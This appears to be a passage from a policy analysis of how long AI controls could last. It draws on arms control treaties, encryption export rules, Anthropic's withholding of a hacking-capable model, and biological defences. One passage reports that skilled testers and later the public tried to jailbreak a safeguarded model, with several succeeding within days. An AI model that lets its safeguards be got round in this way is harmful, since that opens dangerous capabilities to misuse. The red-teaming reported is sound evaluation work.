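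Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Inspections and data exchanges stopped, but both governments said they were still keeping to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the United States did not respond, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

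The American objection was mainly about China. Salon's *We’re at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that real arms control is impossible without China. But China refuses to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The article puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 each.

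Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

Because New START had an end date, it could lapse without anyone having to reject it. If its term had been unlimited, President Trump would have had to give notice of withdrawal and defend the decision. That might have saved the treaty, though he had already been willing to withdraw from the INF Treaty.

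### Separate end dates in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave each restriction its own end date. For ten years, Iran would enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

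This sequence was sensible because inspectors would still be there to see what Iran did after the restrictions ended. But American opponents argued that Iran only had to wait for them to end, and could then legally build an enrichment industry large enough to produce a bomb within weeks.

When Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, one of his reasons was that its limits would expire, although the 15-year limit on enrichment was due to last until about 2031. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade.

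Another end date in the Iran nuclear deal led to a confrontation in 2025. The remaining members' power to bring back UN sanctions would expire that October, so Britain, France and Germany had to use it before then or not at all. They started the process in August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September.

### From a 25-year trial to an unlimited term

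Neither superpower wanted an end date in the NPT. The American draft of 1965 had an indefinite duration and the Soviet draft of 1967 an unlimited one. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, traces the treaty's 25-year term to America's European allies, who would have to forgo nuclear weapons while the great powers kept theirs.

Their objections resemble those in the AI debate. The Swiss government found a permanent commitment "hardly conceivable" in a field that was developing so quickly and unpredictably. West German officials feared that their industry would fall behind. Italy's representative, Roberto Caracciolo, compared an unlimited treaty to an iron corset that might burst. Italy proposed renewable terms, with a chance to leave at the end of each, but the Soviet Union thought this made leaving too easy. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25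 years, which the historian Mohamed Shaker connects to how old nuclear technology was at the time.

Article X.2 of the treaty required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Letting the treaty end was not an option under the article.

By 1995 the Europeans had changed their minds. Onderco explains that the United States had reassured them with military help and promises of protection, and that nuclear weapons had come to seem undesirable in countries such as Germany. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos treats the NPT as a case in which states did not know how the agreement would work and used its first term to find out. That seems right, but the United States also spent those 25 years making membership safer for its allies.

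The opposition now came mostly from developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement. They thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm and wanted to keep some pressure on them. Onderco lists three alternatives to an indefinite extension:

- a green-light rolling extension, in which each new period begins only if members vote for it
- a red-light rolling extension, in which each new period begins unless members vote to stop
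- an extension with conditions attached

The conference chose the indefinite extension in May 1995, along with promises of stronger reviews and progress on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons could then no longer threaten to withhold a renewal. They could still withdraw, but that would endanger their own security as much as anyone else's. An AI regime in which a few countries keep the most advanced systems would face the same complaint. A first term with a real vote at the end would give the other members some leverage.

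### Whether the NPT worked

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have them too. Critics of the treaty count these four as failures. Its defenders point to the roughly 180 countries that have none, and to President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

Of the four states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it, and Israel probably had a weapon before it took effect. Only North Korea joined, built weapons and left. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many members do not accept that the second withdrawal was valid. Finke found no other state that had used the withdrawal clause.

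In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park defend the treaty even on North Korea, arguing that people who call the case a failure overlook how the treaty's inspections exposed what North Korea was doing. Exposing the programme was an achievement, but other governments had years of warning and still did not stop it.

New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* compares these four countries with cases of rollback, in which states gave up weapons or the effort to build them. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined soon afterwards.

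The hardest thing to judge is how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Most members could never have afforded a bomb or had no enemy that would make one worthwhile. Onderco cites research finding that states facing more severe threats were less likely to sign. So the long list of members overstates the treaty's effect. But the critics' count of four leaves out countries such as Sweden and South Korea, which seriously explored building weapons and then stopped. American alliances were probably a large part of why South Korea stopped, and the treaty gave its neighbours some assurance that it had.

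The NPT arguably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a good deal but did not prevent it. That is a good result for a treaty limiting which states have nuclear weapons, but the same record would be much worse for one meant to keep a pandemic weapon from terrorists, where four failures in half a century could be intolerable.

### Agreements with no end date

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that if either side could shoot down the other's missiles, both would build more of them. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal took effect six months later. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by START II, another arms treaty, which had never entered into force.

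Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which was not a party, had built a large force of such missiles.

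Under the Iran deal, inspections were to continue after the main restrictions ended, whereas the INF Treaty's restriction was indefinite but its inspections lasted only 13 years. The INF arrangement looks worse, since members still had to comply after they could no longer inspect each other. However, inspectors could visit only declared sites, so they might have missed the Russian missile even if inspections had continued.

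Few agreements bind their members permanently and without exception. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70% of the 234 agreements in her sample let members withdraw and 19% have escape clauses, which release a member from some obligations while it remains a member. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Notice periods vary widely. Where a treaty implies a right to leave but gives no notice period, the legal default is 12 months, but *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from that figure. Judging by Finke's percentile for a four-month notice, around seven in ten of the agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) required at least four months, so the three months in the NPT, the BWC and New START is unusually short.

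The short notice periods in arms control treaties are surprising, because arms control has many enforcement problems, and *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that agreements with such problems tend to have longer notice periods. The periods are probably short because governments won't wait a year to respond to a threat to their survival. But a long notice period protects the members who stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) discusses the theory that a withdrawal clause, particularly one with long notice, can make states more willing to join an environmental treaty in which others might take advantage of them.

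### A ban that lasted because it was easy to break

An arms control agreement can last without achieving its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and no country has ever withdrawn from it. But it also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program while it was a member.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value. A country that has already decided to give up a weapon loses little by promising never to have it. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but soon secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin,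 admitted that the military was responsible.

The Soviet Union had no reason to withdraw, since it could cheat and still benefit from other members' restraint. If there had been inspectors, it might have refused to sign or left within a few years, and the convention would look less durable today. Members later spent several years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose its companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats.

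The convention still did some good. It strengthened the taboo against biological weapons and gave other governments grounds to press Yeltsin to end the programme. But its age doesn't show that an indefinite halt to AI would work. If governments could hide a dangerous training run as easily as the Soviet Union hid its laboratories, an AI ban could also stay in force for 50 years while governments secretly broke it.

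### Encryption and cheap computing

The American controls on encryption were not a treaty, but they are a closer precedent for AI than the controls on any of the weapons above, because the government was trying to restrict software. For decades it treated strong encryption as a munition that companies could not export without a licence, under a rule with no end date.

In the 1990s, the main test for exporting ordinary encryption software from the United States was the length of its secret key. An attacker who tries every possible key has to search 2^n of them, where n is the number of bits, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. American companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for the government's code-breakers to search.

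In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations in his spare time. The US government began allowing 56-bit keys in some products, which are 2^16, or 65,536, times harder to search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one of those in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. If computing power had doubled every 18 months, the extra 16 bits would have lasted 24 years. They lasted about three because the group designed chips for this one task instead of using general-purpose computers.

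The export limit on encryption strength stayed the same, but the encryption it allowed became too weak to be useful. American software companies could not sell secure products abroad, but foreign competitors could. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and any home computer could run it. Programmers published the code on the internet and in printed books, which the export rules did not cover. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption, whatever its strength, after a review.

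A cap on training compute would have the same weakness, but it might face less political opposition. Encryption protects its users, and nearly everyone wanted it, including banks and parts of the government. Fewer people would want a model that helps people make pathogens. Governments could also count AI chips, while they had nothing comparable to count for encryption.

Some of the encryption rules still exist, mostly as paperwork. Officials loosened the rules gradually over about four years, once the costs to American business were obvious, even though the rules had no sunset clause or conditions for relaxing them. An indefinite control can therefore end when it stops making sense, although companies lost several years of sales first.

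### What predicted survival

Whether a treaty had a fixed term or was indefinite mostly determined how it ended. The fixed-term START treaties expired, and the indefinite ABM and INF treaties ended when a member withdrew. But it is hard to see a difference in how long the countries cooperated. START I and New START together limited American and Russian arsenals for about 31 years, from 1994 to 2026 with one gap, which is as long as the INF Treaty lasted.

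Stable technology helped treaties last, and so did a good definition of what they banned. The BWC bans any biological agent that a state holds for no peaceful purpose, so genetic engineering did not make it obsolete. A rule written as a number of bits had no such protection. The NPT fell in between, because centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide, but a bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium. AI has changed faster than any of these technologies, and a ban based on purpose would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

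Verification affected whether states complied with a treaty more than whether they stayed in it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, has outlasted most of the verified treaties despite massive cheating. New START had some of the most thorough inspections ever negotiated, but Russia still stopped taking part in them, and the United States did not agree to extend the limits informally.

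Broad initial support has not guaranteed that a treaty will last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, a law review article, argues that treaties adopted with wide agreement are often fragile, while those that overcome strong opposition are more durable. The American record offers some support for this, though the pattern is weak. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents withdrew from both. New START passed by only 71 to 26 and ran for its full 15 years. But START I passed by 93 to 6 and also ran its full term.

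Shared interest explains more than any of these. Japan stayed in the naval treaty while it valued a smaller American fleet, and the coffee agreements ended when the United States no longer needed to prop up Latin American economies. But this explanation can be circular if people infer from a treaty's survival that its members still wanted it. It can predict a treaty's end only if changes in the members' interests are visible beforehand.

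Threats from outside the agreement are probably what weakened support for these treaties. Bush cited rogue states when he left the ABM Treaty, and the Trump administration cited China over both the INF Treaty and New START. The NPT avoided much of this problem by admitting nearly every country, although three that stayed out built nuclear weapons. Outsiders had decades to become a threat to the American–Russian treaties, but MIRI estimates that they might need only a couple of years to threaten a joint American–Chinese pause in AI.

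## Whether defences can be ready before controls fail

A control that will fail within a few years can still be worth having if people can defend themselves by then. For misuse, a temporary control is enough if defences are in place before the dangerous ability spreads. If no defence is possible, the control has to last, or something else has to replace it, such as a control on the materials an attacker needs.

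Defenders have as long as the adaptation buffer lasts, including any delay that the control adds. With six months' warning, an eight-month lag and a control that adds a year, they have 26 months. A defence that takes 18 months to put in place will be ready, but one that takes three years will be ten months late. A defence is ready only when people are using it, since an uninstalled patch or a vaccine still in the factory protects nobody.

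Few defences stop every attack, so whether they are ready also depends on how much harm a society can tolerate. Stopping nine attacks in ten might be enough against online fraud but not against engineered pandemics.

### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic tried this approach with software on 7 April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

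Outsiders disagreed about Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction on Mythos sounded necessary. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

They could both be right, because finding a flaw is a separate skill from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for much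 more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw. Withholding the model therefore probably slowed attackers more than early access helped defenders, who could already find many flaws with older models.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Companies like Mozilla can move quickly because they control their own code and employ people to fix it.

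Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and the work went more slowly there. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they needed more time to write patches. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
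|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about three reported flaws a day. At that rate they would need almost four more years to deal with the reports they already have. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports don't describe real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl examined 34 reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

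*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the dashboard's total. It also treats more than 1,600 duplicate entries as a sign that other people found the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so these entries mostly show that the count of discoveries was too high.

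VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Perhaps few of the flaws were useful to attackers, or perhaps defenders fixed the useful ones in time, but the number alone doesn't show which.

### From a patch to a protected computer

On average, maintainers took two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. Users then had to get the patch and install it, which can add to the delay. For example, Anthropic reported a Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. Linux's developers fixed it in mid-October, but the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still listed them as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection used in Anthropic's demonstration,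 and somebody already seemed to be scanning for the flaw.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the danger can rise until users install it. In October, Infosecurity Magazine cited Moody's as saying that flaws that attackers were already exploiting typically took three months to patch.

Adding partners gave more defenders a head start but didn't remove this delay. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That brought the total to only about 200, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Later that month, the export order interrupted defenders' access.

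In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor model. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching. Restricting what users can get from a model can last longer than restricting who may use it, because it hinders defenders less.

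### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. An early version of Mythos was already close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, although the version given to defenders was clearly better at writing exploits. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had safeguards that blocked much cyber work.

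By the end of the year, OpenAI's models could do considerably more than Mythos had shown in April. Mythos had been the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

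The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it does show that defences designed for what AI could do in April may not be enough by December.

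Open-weight models matter more for how long the control can work, because users can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open models, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos between August and November 2026. It may well come later, because Mythos was ahead of the trend and open models have been weaker at hacking than their general scores suggest.

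Some people hope that defenders can stay ahead of attackers by always having a newer model. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, as part of a broader effort. If defenders' models are six months ahead, defenders have six months to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes, and the evidence from Glasswing suggests that many can't yet do this in time.

In the longer run, AI may favour software defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later. A little more searching for flaws gives attackers new ways in, but a thorough enough search lets defenders close nearly all of them. Nobody seems close to searching that thoroughly. In October OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced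 948 working exploits at about $1,300 each. Each exploit could turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Other contributors patched more than 100 such flaws during the ten days the search took.

A temporary control can therefore be enough against cyberattacks, because defences exist and software makers can copy a fix at almost no cost. But eight months was too short for many open-source projects. Withholding a model for longer would help only if maintainers could fix flaws faster, so paying people to write and install patches would probably do more than withholding the model for another few months.

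### Why biology takes longer

Defending people against a new pathogen requires physical goods and trained staff. Screening orders of synthetic DNA for known pathogens is the defence closest to being ready, and it could stop an attacker who has expert advice but no sample of the pathogen.

Leading DNA manufacturers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009, but coverage is incomplete. In a 2023 test, researchers asked 38 suppliers for disguised fragments of a dangerous virus, and 36 sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team had warned the software makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This was a small, successful version of what Anthropic attempted with Glasswing, and it was easier because only a few programs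 needed updating.

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes putting AI into the DNA production process, where it could stop orders containing toxin genes or unusual combinations. Legislation may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The 2024 US screening rules applied to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Within a year or two, a determined government could probably require every domestic supplier to screen orders, but an attacker could still order from abroad or use a benchtop DNA printer unless the rules covered those too.

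Governments can build stockpiles early because doing so takes money more than time, but they often fail to maintain them. The United States used most of its stock of N95 respirators (close-fitting masks) in the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Respirators are particularly useful as preparation for AI misuse because they work against almost any airborne pathogen, so governments do not have to predict which one an attacker will choose.

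Vaccines usually have to match the pathogen. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. A year after the first vaccinations, only just over half the world's people had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut those 326 days to 100. But an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so other measures would have to slow its spread until the vaccine arrived.

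Governments can prepare some defences before they know what the pathogen is. Toner suggests disease monitoring, factories that can quickly increase production, and vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole groups of viruses. Nobody can reliably say when those vaccines and drugs will be ready, so if a temporary control on AI depends on having them, we can only guess how long it would need to last.

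### What a trial of novices can show

The biological defences are needed sooner if AI already helps novices in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet between June and August 2025. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code.

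Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow that the team used as its main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though chance could plausibly explain even this. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

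The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also shows why high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. But because only nine people completed the workflow, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, which would matter if many people attempted the work. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups, who need help with different things.

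The trial can't show what newer models do. The models it tested were already old when the results came out in February 2026, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Newer models could give better advice on why an experiment failed, and users may have become better at asking for it. The results are still a reason to be less confident that the danger had already arrived in 2025. If it hadn't, there would be more time to prepare than the written tests suggested. A government that wanted to use such trials to decide how long to keep a control would have to repeat them with every major generation of models.

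If manual skill remains a barrier for some years, a temporary control on biology models could allow enough time to put screening and stockpiles in place. If AI removes that barrier sooner, those defences will be late, and the vaccines will take even longer.

### When no defence will ever be ready

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known case for lasting control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot uninvent a technology.

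His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone considers wrong.
- Countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
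- People have a wide range of motives, and at least a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by half for more than a decade.

In the example closest to AI misuse, Bostrom imagines a world where physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Deterring most people would not help much. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 800 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore thinks a civilisation in this position would need extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps with everyone wearing a device that constantly recorded them. For dangers created by states, it would need strong global governance.

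He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant stay in power.

The hypothesis is hard to apply because it doesn't identify any real technology as a black ball. An engineered pandemic is the most plausible candidate, but the defences above would at least reduce the damage. To justify permanent control, a government would need evidence that these defences could not reduce the damage enough. Bostrom's supporters can reply that such evidence may arrive too late to act on.

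The urn metaphor also makes inventions look more independent of each other than they are. Respirators and faster vaccine development make a new virus less dangerous, so a technology that would have been a black ball in 1950 might not be one in 2050. Bostrom accepts this, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If that works, controls on a dangerous technology have to last only until the protective technologies are ready.

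Other critics fear the controls more than the risks they are meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a stable world dictatorship would itself be a global catastrophe, and that better surveillance would make one more likely to last. Toner has a similar worry about people in AI safety who "argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution to technological risks". A regime powerful enough to watch everyone would also be very hard to remove if the danger passed.

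Universal surveillance might not work. In the example of the 800 people, the police have to be almost perfect everywhere, including in countries with corrupt or incompetent governments. Bostrom takes this as a reason for stronger control, but it is also a reason to doubt that any control on an ability that is cheap to acquire could succeed for long. On his assumptions, a world that can't achieve such control is likely to be devastated whether or not it tries.

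For biology, governments could instead keep controlling dangerous samples, synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, even after anyone can get AI advice. These controls might have to last indefinitely. They would fail if making DNA at home became as cheap as running an AI model, so governments should track that cost as closely as they track the models.

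## How restrictions would be lifted

Governments can often see when a control is failing, because the thing it restricts gets cheaper or more common, but they find it harder to tell when a control is no longer needed. Finke examines that question in detail for an agreement in which the NATO states and China cap training compute.

### Four criteria and seven conditions

A good test for raising the cap would meet four criteria. It would be accurate: the parties could pass it only after dealing with the dangers, even if companies tried hard to satisfy its wording and other groups tried just as hard to prevent that. It would be verifiable, so every party could see whether it had been met and trust the evidence. It would preserve sovereignty by leaving each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changed. And it would have a precedent in a treaty that worked.

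Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The evidence for that fear is a 2023 statement signed by leading figures in AI from both countries, but most signatories were researchers and executives, not heads of government. Less frightened governments would care more about sovereignty and verifiability.

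The paper scores seven kinds of condition but doesn't add up the scores. The last column below gives illustrative totals, which count low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 from most to least important.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
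| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
| A party withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| Conditions to be written later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium | – |

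An absence of incidents ranks second, which is hard to believe. People would keep using existing models under the cap, so a few years without incidents would show that society can live with those models but provide little evidence about models that nobody had been allowed to train. Finke makes this objection too but still rates the condition's accuracy as medium.

The high score for verifiability also looks generous. Investigators may not know whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the parties would also have to agree on an acceptable number. If accuracy were rated low and verifiability medium, this condition would score 15 and come last.

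Using the global project as the condition for lifting the cap has a similar problem. Anyone can see whether a joint project exists, but AI could still be unsafe, because the project only makes it easier to spend enough on safety. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

The paper rates the precedent for an agreement with no condition for lifting restrictions as low in its text but medium in its table. Both ratings are defensible, because arms control treaties usually have no test for success, which is strong precedent, but nearly always let members leave, so there is little precedent for an agreement that forbids it.

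Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's resilience, gets the only high score for accuracy, but that score is for an ideal test that nobody has written. One candidate would require a capable model to produce no harmful output when skilled people attack its safeguards. In an early trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the public was invited to try, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had been the condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it too soon.

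Other candidates include mathematical proofs that a system can't produce harmful output, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers. Neither exists for a frontier model.

The parties could instead ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, the paper's rule would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place, which is evidently backwards. Even with the wording corrected, a government might reject the council's conclusion because it worried more about unemployment or was willing to accept more risk.

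These tests all check whether the danger is now low enough. Nick Bostrom has proposed considering how fast it is falling. His argument, as Carlsmith summarises it, considers only people alive today. Safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, but just under 1% of the world's population dies during each year of delay. Another year of safety work is worth the wait for them if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%, but not if it would cut the risk only to 19.5%.

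On this reasoning, Bostrom favours delays of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high. Carlsmith objects that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. Counting them would justify a longer wait, although civilisation would face other dangers during that wait. Governments could therefore accept the same safety evidence but want to lift the cap in different years because they disagree about how much future people matter.

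### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions for lifting the cap. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

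The precedent is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries mainly to research. Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals followed two years later. AI is developing too fast to follow that order, so governments would set the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. This would also give them time to see how the cap affected safety research before deciding what to require of that research.

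This is sensible because so little is known about what a good condition would be. But the recommended option is the only one without a score for accuracy, the most important criterion.

A bigger problem is that the cap expires unless it is extended, so a government that wants to resume can reject the proposed conditions and then refuse the extension. More cautious governments know this and may accept weak conditions to avoid having none. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide, but that won't help if the government holding out is the United States or China. If the cap continued by default, as under MIRI's draft, any government content with the halt would have the advantage instead.

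The right to withdraw weakens the five-year commitment further. A party that cites extraordinary events can leave on four months' notice, so in practice the others can count on it staying for only four months. Finke would drop this right if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI. This would make the commitment firmer, but parties would also be more tempted to break it.

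### Who would certify that it is safe

Scher and colleagues suggest that four things might have to be in place before the halt ends:

- an alignment research field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a cautious, globally monitored development project

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment, geopolitical instability or the concentration of power. The draft doesn't assign anyone to judge whether these conditions have been met. The technical body's tests are meant for adjusting the compute limits, and a test of a small model can't establish that a method will work on a superintelligence.

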